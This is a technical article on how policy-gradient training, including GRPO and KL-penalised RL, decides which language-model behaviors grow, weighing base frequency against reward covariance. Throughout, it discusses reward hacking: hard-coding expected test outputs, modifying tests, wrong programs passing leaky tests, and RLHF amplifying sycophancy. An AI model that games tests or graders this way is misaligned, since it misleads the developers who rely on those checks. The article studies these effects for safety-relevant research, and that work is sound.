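# Reward covariance and base frequency: what decides which behaviors policy-gradient training amplifies

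## How policy-gradient training changes the frequency of a behavior

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in the training of many language models. The model answers many prompts, a scoring procedure grades each answer, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The developers choose the prompts and the grading, but not the habits the model learns. A model rewarded for passing software tests may learn to write better code, or it may learn to hard-code the outputs that the tests expect.

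Suppose that before training, a model shows one habit in 60% of its answers and another in 2%. The common habit gets more practice because it appears in nearly every batch, but training may strengthen the rare one more if it earns almost full marks and the common one earns middling marks. Geodesic's post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a similar case, in which a coding model can either attempt its tasks faithfully, which works 80% of the time, or "hack" by collecting the reward without doing the task, which works every time. If the model rarely hacks at the start, will training still make hacking more common?

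### The policy-gradient formula

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. This probability distribution is called the *policy*, π(y | x), where x is the prompt and y is the response. A *rollout* is one complete response sampled from the policy during training, and the *reward* r(x, y) is the score a grader gives it. The grader may be a program that checks the answer or a second model trained to imitate human preferences. The *starting model* is the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning begins. It is either a base model, which has only learned to predict text, or a model that developers have already fine-tuned on demonstrations.

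The aim is to raise the expected reward J, which is the sum, over all responses, of each response's probability times its reward. No computer can carry out that sum, because there are far too many possible responses. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, goes through the standard way around the problem. When the parameters θ change, J changes by the sum of r · ∇π, where ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase in the parameters. The chain rule gives ∇π = π · ∇ log π, and with that substitution the impossible sum becomes an average over the policy's own samples:

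∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Policy-gradient training samples rollouts from the model, finds the direction in parameter space that would make each one more probable, and takes a step along the reward-weighted average of those directions. The expectation is over the model's own responses, so responses it gives often appear often in the average, and a response it never gives contributes nothing, however much reward it would have earned.

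If every reward is positive, the formula pushes every sampled rollout upward, and the pushes partly cancel because probabilities have to sum to one. So practitioners subtract a *baseline* b from the reward. This leaves the expected gradient alone, since the average of ∇ log π under the policy is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. What the baseline reduces is noise. When b is the average reward expected on that prompt, the difference r − b is the *advantage* A, and the formula becomes

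∇J = E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Policy-gradient training makes a rollout more probable if its reward is above the average for its prompt and less probable if it is below, ignoring how updates on other rollouts affect its probability.

The same formula can also be written as a covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, point out that because ∇ log π (which statisticians call the score) averages to zero, the policy gradient equals the covariance between the reward and the score. This is an identity, so no one in the dispute can deny that covariance with reward drives the update. But the score is a vector with one entry for each of the model's parameters, perhaps billions of them, so covariance with the score is far removed from covariance with a behavior that a person could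 name and count.

### How GRPO scores rollouts

The baseline has to come from somewhere. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate it, typically about as large as the policy itself. Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped the second network. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, draws a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group's own mean reward as the baseline. In the original version it also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

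Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding problem and two pass, with reward 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The mean reward is 0.25, so subtracting it gives each pass a score of +0.75 and each fail −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, changes the scores to about +1.73 and −0.58. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the prompt contributes no reward signal.

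Shao and colleagues drew 64 rollouts per question when they trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent GRPO-style method for a model that writes software, uses a terminal and searches the web.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. The division doesn't change the ranking of rollouts within a prompt, because they all have the same divisor, but it does change how much weight each prompt gets. On a prompt where half the rollouts pass, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the division doubles every advantage; where 2% pass, it is 0.14 and the division multiplies them by about seven. Liu, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division. Lambert notes that omitting it reduces the weight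 of prompts that rollouts rarely answer correctly, which may be the prompts the model can learn the most from. Han and Hu show that, without the division, the group-mean method is the ordinary sample estimate of the covariance between reward and score, up to a constant factor of (G − 1)/G.

GRPO also has two mechanisms that limit changes to the policy. The first is clipping, which comes from PPO. Once a token's probability has moved past a set bound in the direction set by the advantage, the token stops contributing to the update on that batch. The second is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model. Lambert reports that many recent training setups for reasoning models turn off the KL penalty.

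When the grader scores only the finished answer, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a rollout opens with a greeting and goes on to a correct proof, the greeting gets as much credit as the proof. Over many rollouts, the greeting's credit tends to cancel out, but only if greetings are no more common in correct rollouts than in incorrect ones. Training can therefore strengthen a habit that is correlated with reward, even if the habit doesn't cause it.

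### Behaviors, base rates and reward gaps

A *behavior* here is a class of rollouts that share a recognizable feature. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists some that worry developers: modifying the tests, hard-coding the expected outputs, and exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation software. The *base rate* p of a behavior is the share of the starting model's rollouts that show it. Its *reward gap* is the mean reward of rollouts with the behavior minus the mean reward of rollouts without it, on the same prompts.

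Rollouts with and without a behavior need to be compared on the same prompts, because pooling different prompts can create a reward gap that the behavior didn't cause. Suppose 90% of rollouts pass on an easy prompt and 10% pass on a hard one, and a verbal tic has no effect on success on either. If the tic appears in 80% of rollouts on the easy prompt and 20% on the hard one, the pooled mean reward is 0.74 with the tic and 0.26 without it, entirely because the tic is more common on the easy prompt. The gap is zero in GRPO, which compares rollouts only with others for the same prompt.

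Developers can also change a behavior's reward gap without changing its base rate in the starting model. Beam's developers had a judge model inspect code that passed its tests, and when the judge flagged a hack, they set the correctness score to zero. A flagged hack therefore earned no more than a failed attempt of the same length. The developers had to keep updating the judge's instructions during the run as new hacks appeared.

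### Frequency is already inside covariance

The *reward covariance* of a behavior is the covariance between showing it, coded as 1 or 0, and the reward. It breaks down into familiar pieces. Write m₁ for the mean reward of rollouts with the behavior, m₀ for the mean reward of those without it, and m for the overall mean, so that m = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀. By definition the covariance is the mean of the product minus the product of the means:

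covariance = p·m₁ − p·m = p(m₁ − m)

The bracket is the behavior's average advantage. Substituting for m gives m₁ − m = (1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), and so

covariance = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) = p(1 − p) × reward gap

The covariance between a behavior and reward equals p(1 − p) times the reward gap, where p is the fraction of rollouts that contain the behavior and the reward gap is the difference in mean reward between rollouts with and without it. The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25, when the behavior appears in half of all rollouts, and shrinks toward zero as the behavior becomes very rare or nearly universal. It is 0.24 at a base rate of 60% and 0.0196 at 2%, so the rarer behavior needs about twelve times the reward gap to have the same covariance.

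Covariance depends on frequency, so it is a bit misleading to treat the two as rival causes. The disagreement is about how frequency and the reward gap combine to produce growth over a whole training run.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) apply the identity to a model's tendency to endorse a user's false beliefs. They study the ideal end point of training with a KL penalty, where each response's probability is its starting probability times e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1; r is the reward and β is the strength of the optimization. When β is small, the rate of the behavior changes by approximately β times its reward covariance in the starting model. If the starting model almost never endorses false beliefs, the factor p(1 − p) in that covariance is close to zero, so the rate hardly changes.

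At larger β, their exact formula keeps the factor p(1 − p) but replaces the gap in mean reward with the gap in the mean of e^(βr), divided by the overall mean of e^(βr). The exponential gives the highest rewards the most weight, so a handful of sycophantic responses with extremely high reward can raise the rate of sycophancy even when sycophantic responses score worse on average. The gap in mean reward is therefore a more reliable guide to gentle optimization than to hard optimization. Their result also describes an ideal endpoint, which a finite run of gradient steps may not reach.

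### Two ways to measure change

Which behavior grows more depends on whether we measure growth in percentage points or relative to the starting frequency. Suppose a common behavior rises from 60% to 62% and a rare one rises from 2% to 4%. Both gain two percentage points, but the rare behavior doubles while the common one grows by only about 3%.

The *log-odds* of a behavior, log(p/(1 − p)), are a fairer scale for comparing changes in common and rare behaviors. They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it, and have no upper or lower limit. A rise from 60% to 62% adds 0.08 to the log-odds, while a rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71, more than eight times as much. A claim that frequency helps a behavior grow can therefore be true in percentage points and false in log-odds, and people who debate it don't always say which they mean.

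*Entropy* measures how much variety remains in the policy's responses as a whole. It is minus the average log-probability of what the policy produces. A policy that always gives the same response has zero entropy, and one that spreads its probability evenly over many responses has high entropy. Entropy can fall while any particular behavior becomes more or less frequent, so a fall in entropy does not by itself show which behaviors are becoming more frequent.

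### Three behaviors, one average

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose that every rollout from a starting model shows exactly one of three behaviors, and that the numbers are the same on every prompt. Behavior C is common, R is rare, and O covers everything else.

| Behavior | Frequency | Mean reward | Advantage | Reward gap | Reward covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.049 | +0.12 | +0.029 |
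| R | 0.02 | 0.90 | +0.449 | +0.46 | +0.009 |
| O | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.101 | −0.16 | −0.038 |

The average reward is 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.35 = 0.451, and each behavior's advantage is its mean reward minus this average. The expected counts in a group of 64 rollouts are about 38 for C, 24 for O and 1 for R.

C and R both earn more than the average reward. R's advantage is about nine times C's, but C's reward covariance is more than three times R's because C is so much more frequent. If "covariance decides" means ranking behaviors by the last column, it favors C, the common behavior, at the first step. People who expect R to overtake C must have something else in mind, perhaps growth on the log-odds scale or growth over many steps as the frequencies and the average change. Which behavior is favored also depends on how heavily the update rule weights rare behaviors.

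*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) finds a version of the same split in research on reward hacking. In one account, trained models inherit their hacks from the base model, and in the other, reinforcement learning amplifies them. For behaviors in general, the frequency view is that training mostly sharpens what the starting model already does, so the base rate best predicts which behaviors will grow, and C is the one to watch. The covariance view is that training increases the frequency of behaviors that correlate with above-average reward on the same prompts, much as fitter types gain share under the replicator equation of evolutionary theory. On this view, a behavior as rare as R can overtake one as common as C.

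## The case that base frequency decides

Many grading schemes give the same reward to behaviors that a developer would want to distinguish. For example, a test suite gives full marks both to a correct program and to one that hard-codes the expected outputs. When two behaviors earn equal rewards, the reward can't explain why one becomes more common than the other. The obvious remaining explanation is how often the starting model produced each of them, and the mathematics of training strongly supports it.

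### With a KL penalty, equal rewards keep their old odds

Suppose training maximizes average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximize is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The second sum is the KL divergence, and β is the price of moving. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the strength of optimization, which is one divided by the β here.)

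To find the best policy, imagine moving a sliver of probability from one response to another. At the optimum no such move can help, so every response must offer the same return on a little extra probability. Differentiating with respect to π(y) gives that return as r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

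π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) ] × e^((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

The new odds between two responses are their old odds times a factor that depends only on the difference in their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the factor is 1 and the odds don't change.

Li and colleagues therefore describe training with a pass/fail reward as a filter. Training changes the total probability of passing responses but not the proportions among them. If the starting model writes a correct program for a prompt 30% of the time, hard-codes the answers 10% of the time, and fails otherwise, the optimum with β = 0.5 is about 62% correct, 21% hard-coded and 17% failing. Hard-coding roughly doubles as a share of all answers but remains a quarter of the passing ones, so people who disagree about whether training "amplifies" hacking may be measuring different shares.

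The filter result holds for each prompt separately, but pooling the prompts can hide it because training adds more passing answers on some prompts than on others. In their small multiplication experiment, Li and colleagues calculated that filtering alone would raise the pooled share of wrong answers among accepted ones by 0.057, even though the share on each prompt stayed fixed. They also point out that the result holds even if training doesn't reach the optimum. Any update that multiplies each response's probability by a factor depending only on its reward preserves the odds between equally rewarded responses at every step.

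When the rewards differ, the same formula gives the reward difference needed to offset a higher base frequency. In the earlier example, behavior C began at 60% and behavior R at 2%, odds of 30 to 1. Suppose every C rollout earned 0.5 and every R rollout 0.9. At the optimum, R is then at least as common as C only if e^(0.4/β) is at least 30, which requires β below about 0.12. With a stronger penalty, C remains more common even though it earns little more than half as much reward as R.

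This part of the case depends on the size of the KL penalty, β, and many recent reasoning models are trained without one. As β approaches zero, a higher base frequency does almost nothing to offset a lower reward. When two behaviors earn the same reward, though, the size of β makes no difference as long as it is above zero.

### Plain gradient ascent favors the commoner of two equals

Without a penalty, training climbs the reward by gradient steps, and the route it takes matters. In the simplest model of this, each possible response to a prompt has its own adjustable score θᵢ, and its probability is e^θᵢ divided by the sum of all such terms. The average reward is J = Σ πⱼrⱼ. Raising θᵢ increases πᵢ at the rate πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and lowers every other πⱼ at the rate πᵢπⱼ. Adding up the effects on reward gives

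∂J/∂θᵢ = πᵢ (rᵢ − J)

Vanilla policy gradient, meaning plain gradient ascent on J in the model's own parameters, moves each score at this rate. Since log(π₁/π₂) is just θ₁ − θ₂, the odds between two responses change at the rate

d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = π₁(r₁ − J) − π₂(r₂ − J)

and if both responses earn a reward of 1, this becomes

d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(1 − J)

The right-hand side is positive whenever response 1 is more common than response 2 and some responses still fail. Both responses have the same advantage, but the model samples response 1 more often, so training raises its score more often. Response 1 then becomes even more common, which widens the gap in how often the two scores are raised. Li and colleagues give the same equation, divided by the number of prompts, and call the behavior "rich-get-richer."

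The earlier prompt has one correct response at 30%, one hard-coded response at 10% and one failing response at 60%. The log odds of the correct response over the hard-coded one initially grow at a rate of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Solving the equations forward gives the path below, shown next to what a pure filter would produce at the same pass rate.

| Pass rate | Filter: correct / hard-coded | Vanilla policy gradient: correct / hard-coded |
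|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 30% / 10% | 30% / 10% |
| 90% | 67.5% / 22.5% | 80% / 10% |
| 99% | 74% / 25% | 95% / 4% |

The odds start at 3 to 1 and rise to 8 to 1, then 24 to 1. The more common response in this example is the honest one, but the equation doesn't depend on that. If the starting model hard-coded 30% of the time and answered correctly 10% of the time, the columns would swap and training would finish with 95% hard-coding, even though the grader never rewarded a hack more than an honest answer. This is probably the strongest theoretical result for the view that base frequency decides, because the two responses have the same reward and advantage, and only their starting frequencies determine which one training amplifies.

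However, this result is about a simplified model. A language model doesn't have a separate parameter for each response, so an update on one response also changes the probabilities of others, including responses to other prompts. The drift also comes from measuring step size in parameters. Like the filter, a natural policy gradient doesn't change the odds between equally rewarded responses, because it measures step size by the change in the policy's distribution. So theory predicts either inheritance or a drift toward the more common response, depending on the update rule, and only an experiment can show which is closer to what happens in practice.

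### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran such an experiment on code. MBPP is a public collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and some wrong programs pass them. A later project, MBPP+, generated about a hundred extra tests per exercise. Zhang used GRPO to train three small instruction-tuned models from different families, Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion parameters), deepseek-coder (1.3 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). Each model was trained in two ways on the same 250 exercises. The "leaky" arm rewarded programs that passed the original tests, while the "hardened" arm rewarded programs that passed the extra tests instead. Everything else was the same in both arms, including the five random seeds, 400 training steps, groups of eight rollouts and no KL penalty. Zhang preregistered the comparison, fixing the main analyses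 and the size of difference that would matter before seeing the data.

A *false positive* in this study is a program that passes the original tests and fails the extra ones. Some of these programs are correct, because some of the extra tests are faulty. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the Qwen runs and judged 47.57% of them to be wrong, with an interval of 36% to 61%.

Because the tests were leaky, training had many chances to strengthen these programs. Of the groups with at least one passing program, 11.9% for Qwen, 13.7% for deepseek-coder and 13.9% for Llama had only false positives among the programs that passed. All of the positive advantage in those groups went to false positives.

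The false positives did not spread during training. In the Qwen runs, they made up 14.5% of rewarded rollouts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a trend that Zhang could not distinguish from zero. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for deepseek-coder. A preregistered follow-up on the deepseek-coder and Llama models, with twice as many steps, found no growth either, although a modest rise could easily have gone undetected in the Llama runs. On exercises outside the training set, the hardened Qwen arm finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead of the leaky one, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had set 1.5 points as the threshold for harm.

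If training didn't create the false positives, the starting model should already have produced them. To check this, Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from each starting model before training and recorded what fraction of the passing ones were false positives. This fraction predicted the exercises on which false positives would later earn reward, with rank correlations of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.70 in the three families. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the fraction put the exercises in exactly the right order.) A second check was exploratory, so it deserves less weight. Zhang took eleven recurring cases in which the trained models gave a characteristic wrong output and sampled the starting models again. Among the starting models' false positives, the same wrong output was at least as common as after training in nine of the eleven cases, or in seven under a different way of averaging. In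 samples that Zhang had not screened with the leaky tests, it was less common than after training in all eleven.

Zhang concludes that the tests selected errors the models were already making, as the filter result would suggest. There is less evidence of drift toward the more common response. If that drift had been strong, false positives should have taken over the exercises where they started as the majority of passing programs, but Zhang found close to zero growth within individual exercises. On the largest recurring error, all 55 programs that Zhang verified as wrong were different, so training hadn't converged on a single wrong program.

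The study is good evidence for inheritance in small models trained on short tasks for a few hundred steps. It is weaker evidence against the covariance view. A false positive and a correct program earn the same reward, so the covariance view also implies that neither should gain on the other.

### Training on coin flips

A better way to distinguish the two views is to make every behavior's reward covariance zero and see whether any behavior still becomes more frequent. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this by giving each rollout a reward of 1 with probability one half, regardless of its content. (The first author, Rulin Shao, is not the Shao of *DeepSeekMath*.) They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty.

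Under random rewards, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Training on correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65.0% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Under random rewards, that share rose to as much as 95.6%. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% to 35% for responses without it, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. The random rewards didn't depend on whether a response contained code or was correct, so reward covariance, at least in expectation, can't explain the increase in code use.

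Shao and colleagues trace the growth to GRPO's clipping. GRPO often takes several gradient steps on the same batch of rollouts, and with the usual setting of 0.2, the clipping bounds lie 20% above and below a token's probability when the model sampled the batch. Under random rewards, the pushes to raise and lower that probability are equally strong on average, so they cancel within the bounds. Outside the bounds, clipping removes the pushes that would move the probability further out, and the remaining pushes bring it back.

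Clipping has asymmetric effects because probabilities can't exceed 1. A token that starts at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 before clipping pulled it down, which is impossible, but clipping still pulls it up if it falls below 0.68. A token that starts at 0.02 is pulled down as soon as it passes 0.024. On this account, clipping favors what the model was already likely to write, because common tokens get only upward corrections while rare tokens are pulled down after a very small increase.

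To test the explanation, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code, and they adjusted the batch sizes in two ways so that each batch got only one gradient step. None of these versions reproduced the steady rise in code use or a robust gain in accuracy. This evidence has two weaknesses. The runs with adjusted batch sizes took only an eighth as many gradient steps, so they may have changed less because they trained less. The runs with clipping switched off in the code were erratic, and some reached high accuracy by chance.

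Oertell, Zhan and colleagues replied that the effect comes from particular algorithms, not from reinforcement learning in general. They trained the same kind of Qwen model on random rewards with four methods. Performance stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, which closely follow the vanilla or natural policy gradient. It changed a lot with PPO and GRPO, which use clipping, but did not reliably improve. GRPO made the model better on one random seed and worse on another. In a toy problem with two actions that were equally good on average, GRPO drifted toward the action that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, did not.

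The toy result is consistent with the drift equation, under which vanilla policy gradient favors the more common of two equally good responses. That drift has the factor (1 − J), or more generally the reward the two responses share minus the average reward, which is zero when every response is equally good. Vanilla policy gradient therefore favors the more common response only while there are worse responses to take probability from, whereas clipping can favor it even when there are none. Frequency can matter through either mechanism, and the random-reward experiments are evidence only for the one that comes from clipping.

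The effect of clipping also depends on the model having established patterns of behavior. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a run with random rewards on an untrained Qwen model with randomly initialized weights. The variety of the model's outputs barely changed during training, whereas clipping clearly changed output variety in pretrained models.

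The gain in accuracy is also in doubt because the model may have seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty graders, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.60% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions postdate the models' training data. Perhaps random rewards just made the model more likely to recite solutions it had memorized.

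Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that memorization is not the full explanation and offer a model of why random rewards could also help on uncontaminated problems. They find that clipping under random rewards makes the policy more deterministic, but that this alone isn't enough to improve it. *Checking the Checkers* lists a third explanation, in which the strength of the starting model matters and the clipping bias is too small to provide a signal. It calls the question open because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

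Contamination is mainly a problem for claims about mathematical ability. Whether or not the model had memorized the answers, it wrote code in about two thirds of its responses before training and in nearly all of them afterward, even though the reward had no connection to code. Reciting a memorized solution would itself be a habit of the starting model. The disagreement between seeds that Oertell and colleagues found is a more serious problem for the frequency view, because a bias toward common habits should push training in the same direction each time. But they report that disagreement for accuracy, and a common habit could in principle grow on both seeds while accuracy rose on one and fell on the other.

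### What the starting model can already do

The random-reward results appeared during a broader debate about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models anything new. Earlier in 2025, Yue and colleagues had argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that it mostly doesn't. They compared how many problems models could solve in a given number of attempts before and after training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts per problem the starting models caught up and often overtook them. On this reading, training *sharpens* the model by making good answers it could already produce more likely. In the same year, Zhao and colleagues, in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained small models from scratch on known mixtures of data so they could trace each style of answer to its source. Reinforcement learning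 then made one style from the pretraining data dominant. Models of different sizes converged on different styles even when they had learned from the same mixture, which suggests that frequency in the data was not the only factor.

The sharpening claim still has support. Li and colleagues cite it in 2026 as consistent with the filter result, and the inherited errors Zhang reports fit it well. Shao and colleagues also endorse it as a hypothesis, but only for the amounts of computation that open-source projects use for this kind of training, so it may not hold for much longer runs.

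Even if the sharpening claim is right, it supports only part of the frequency view. It implies that the starting model must sometimes produce a behavior for training to amplify it, as the policy-gradient formula already does, but not that the most common behavior will grow the most. An answer the starting model gives once in a hundred attempts counts as something it "can already do," and so does an answer it gives sixty times in a hundred.

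### Common habits that training weakens

*Spurious Rewards* also contains cases in which a common habit became rarer during training. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the mathematics model, wrote code in 92.2% of its responses to the MATH-500 problems before training. Its responses with code were right 39.9% of the time, and those without code 61.5%. When Shao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, the model used code less despite this high base rate, and much of its improvement came from problems on which it switched to ordinary language.

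Something similar happened in the mathematics model, where code helped at first. With rewards for correct answers, code use rose sharply early in training, then gradually declined as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. Under random rewards, which this improvement could not affect, code use stayed high.

The case that base frequency decides which behaviors training amplifies is therefore strongest when the behaviors earn equal reward, as with right and wrong programs that pass the same tests, or when the reward is uninformative, as with a coin flip. When the grader rewards one behavior more than another, a KL penalty can preserve some of a common behavior's initial advantage, but a starting frequency of 92% was not enough to preserve a habit that made the model's answers worse.

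## The case that covariance with reward decides

A habit that appears in 92% of a model's responses can still become rarer with training. On the covariance view, training works like natural selection, with reward in place of offspring. A common trait becomes rarer when the animals that carry it leave fewer offspring than average, and a rare trait can spread through a whole population when its carriers leave more. For one kind of update the comparison is exact, and it predicts when a rare behavior will overtake a common one.

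### Price's equation

Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, gave a short formula for how selection changes a population's average. Suppose parent i has a trait of size zᵢ and leaves wᵢ offspring, whose average trait is zᵢ + Δzᵢ. The average among all the offspring is Σ wᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) / Σ wᵢ. Subtracting the average among the parents gives

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + mean(w · Δz) / w̄

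where w̄ is the average number of offspring. The first term is selection, and it is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second is transmission, which covers any differences between offspring and their own parents.

Price wrote the formula for gene frequencies but pointed out that it also works outside genetics, using a college course as his example. If students with higher IQs are more likely to pass, and nobody's IQ changes during the course, the selection term gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enter and those who pass. If the course changes IQs, the transmission term accounts for the rest of the difference. Frank (1995) notes that Robertson and Li found the selection term independently and discusses whether a single theory of selection could also cover trial-and-error learning.

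Price's equation is true of any change, so it can't settle the dispute by itself. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses it to write natural selection, gradient descent and many other algorithms in one common form, and states explicitly that it is only a notation for describing change. For a language model, w is a response's new probability divided by its old one. A behavior's share then changes by its covariance with w under every update rule, including rules that favor common responses. The covariance view also needs the claim that a response's relative growth depends on its reward and not on how common it is.

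### The replicator equation

That claim is true of natural policy gradient, which looks for the change in the policy that raises average reward the most for a given amount of KL divergence. If each response's probability changes by a small amount dπᵢ, the average reward rises by Σ rᵢ dπᵢ, and the KL divergence between the old and new policies is about half of Σ (dπᵢ)²/πᵢ. The step therefore maximizes

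Σ rᵢ dπᵢ − (1/2η) Σ (dπᵢ)²/πᵢ

where η sets the step size and the changes have to sum to zero. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to every dπᵢ equals the same constant λ, which gives dπᵢ = η πᵢ (rᵢ − λ). These changes sum to zero only if λ is the average reward J. With many small steps, and with t standing for the total of the step sizes so far,

dπᵢ/dt = πᵢ (rᵢ − J)

This is the replicator equation. Each response's probability grows, relative to its current value, at a rate equal to the response's reward minus the average reward. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) reach the same equation for a model that mixes several fixed policies, where training changes only the policies' weights.

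Now give every response a number zᵢ for some trait, such as its length. Multiplying the replicator equation by zᵢ and adding up over all responses gives the rate of change of the average trait:

dz̄/dt = Σ πᵢ zᵢ (rᵢ − J) = Cov(z, r)

This is the selection term in Price's equation, with reward as fitness. The transmission term is zero because the update doesn't change a response's traits. For example, a program that hard-codes its outputs still hard-codes them after the update, which changes only how likely the model is to write that program.

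If z is 1 for responses that show a behavior and 0 for the others, then z̄ is the behavior's share p, and its covariance with reward is p(1 − p) times the reward gap. The log-odds of a behavior change 1/(p(1 − p)) times as fast as p does. The two factors cancel, leaving

d/dt log(p/(1 − p)) = reward gap

The strongest result for the covariance view is that a behavior with a reward gap of 0.46 gains log-odds at a rate of 0.46 whether it makes up 60% of rollouts, 2%, or one in a million. In the earlier example, the common behavior C has more than three times the reward covariance of the rare behavior R, so C gains more percentage points at first. But R's reward gap is nearly four times C's, so R's log-odds rise nearly four times as fast.

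### When R overtakes C

Both of these quantities change as the shares change, so finding out which behavior ends up ahead means following the whole run. The replicator equation has a simple solution if every C rollout earns 0.5, every R rollout 0.9 and every other rollout 0.35. Each behavior's share at time t is proportional to its starting share times e^(reward × t), so R catches C when

0.02 · e^(0.9t) = 0.60 · e^(0.5t)

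which happens at t = ln(30)/0.4, or about 8.5.

| t | C | R | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 2% | 38% |
| 4 | 66% | 11% | 23% |
| 8.5 | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| 12 | 19% | 79% | 2% |

C grows at first because it earns more than the average reward. It peaks at about 66% near t = 3.6, when the average reaches 0.5, and then shrinks as R pushes the average higher. By t = 4, R has grown more than fivefold, but C is still more common than it was at the start, so a developer who stopped the run then might conclude that base frequency had decided the outcome.

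Starting frequency still matters in this calculation, but only through its logarithm. If R started at one in a million instead of 2%, its starting share would be 20,000 times smaller, but it would catch C only roughly four times as late, at about t = 33. Dividing the difference in reward by 20,000 would make the crossing 20,000 times as late. The same calculation, with 1/β in place of t, gives the crossing at β ≈ 0.12 in the optimum with a KL penalty.

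Reward can overcome any starting frequency except zero. *PRICE-RL*, a 2026 method for designing biological sequences, addresses this by splitting each update into the two terms of the Price equation. The selection term reweights variants the policy can already produce, and the transmission term moves the policy into new regions of sequence space.

### Learning rules that follow the replicator equation

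The link between reinforcement learning and the replicator equation is older than language models. In 1997 the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin studied a simple learner that picks an action at random according to its current probabilities, then shifts probability toward that action in proportion to the payoff. Picking action a raises π(a) by a small multiple of r(a)(1 − π(a)), and picking another action b lowers π(a) by the same multiple of r(b)π(a). Weighting these changes by how often each action is picked gives an average change proportional to π(a)(r(a) − J), so with small steps the learner follows the replicator equation. A rare action is picked less often, but each pick adds about as much probability as it would for a somewhat more common action with the same payoff, so rarity doesn't slow the action's growth relative to its current probability.

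Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to neural networks in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*. Plain policy gradient multiplies the update to each action's score by that action's current probability, so the scores of rare actions change slowly. They removed this factor with a one-line change that skips the gradient through the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. They proved that their rule takes a natural gradient at the policy's outputs and an ordinary gradient through the rest of the network.

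Hennes and colleagues illustrated the difference with a coin-matching game. The learner scores by matching an opponent who plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. It also has a third action that always loses. By the time the opponent switches, the learner has almost stopped playing tails, which is now the best action. The researchers compared plain policy gradient with Hedge, a much-studied algorithm equivalent to the replicator equation in discrete time, and measured how far each learner fell short of the best fixed action. Hedge's shortfall stayed constant however long the game lasted, while plain policy gradient's grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

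This shows that a learner can quickly make a rare action common if its update follows the replicator equation. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the learner in the game received the payoff of every action in every round, while a language model in training gets rewards only for the rollouts it samples.

### A rare policy overtakes a common one

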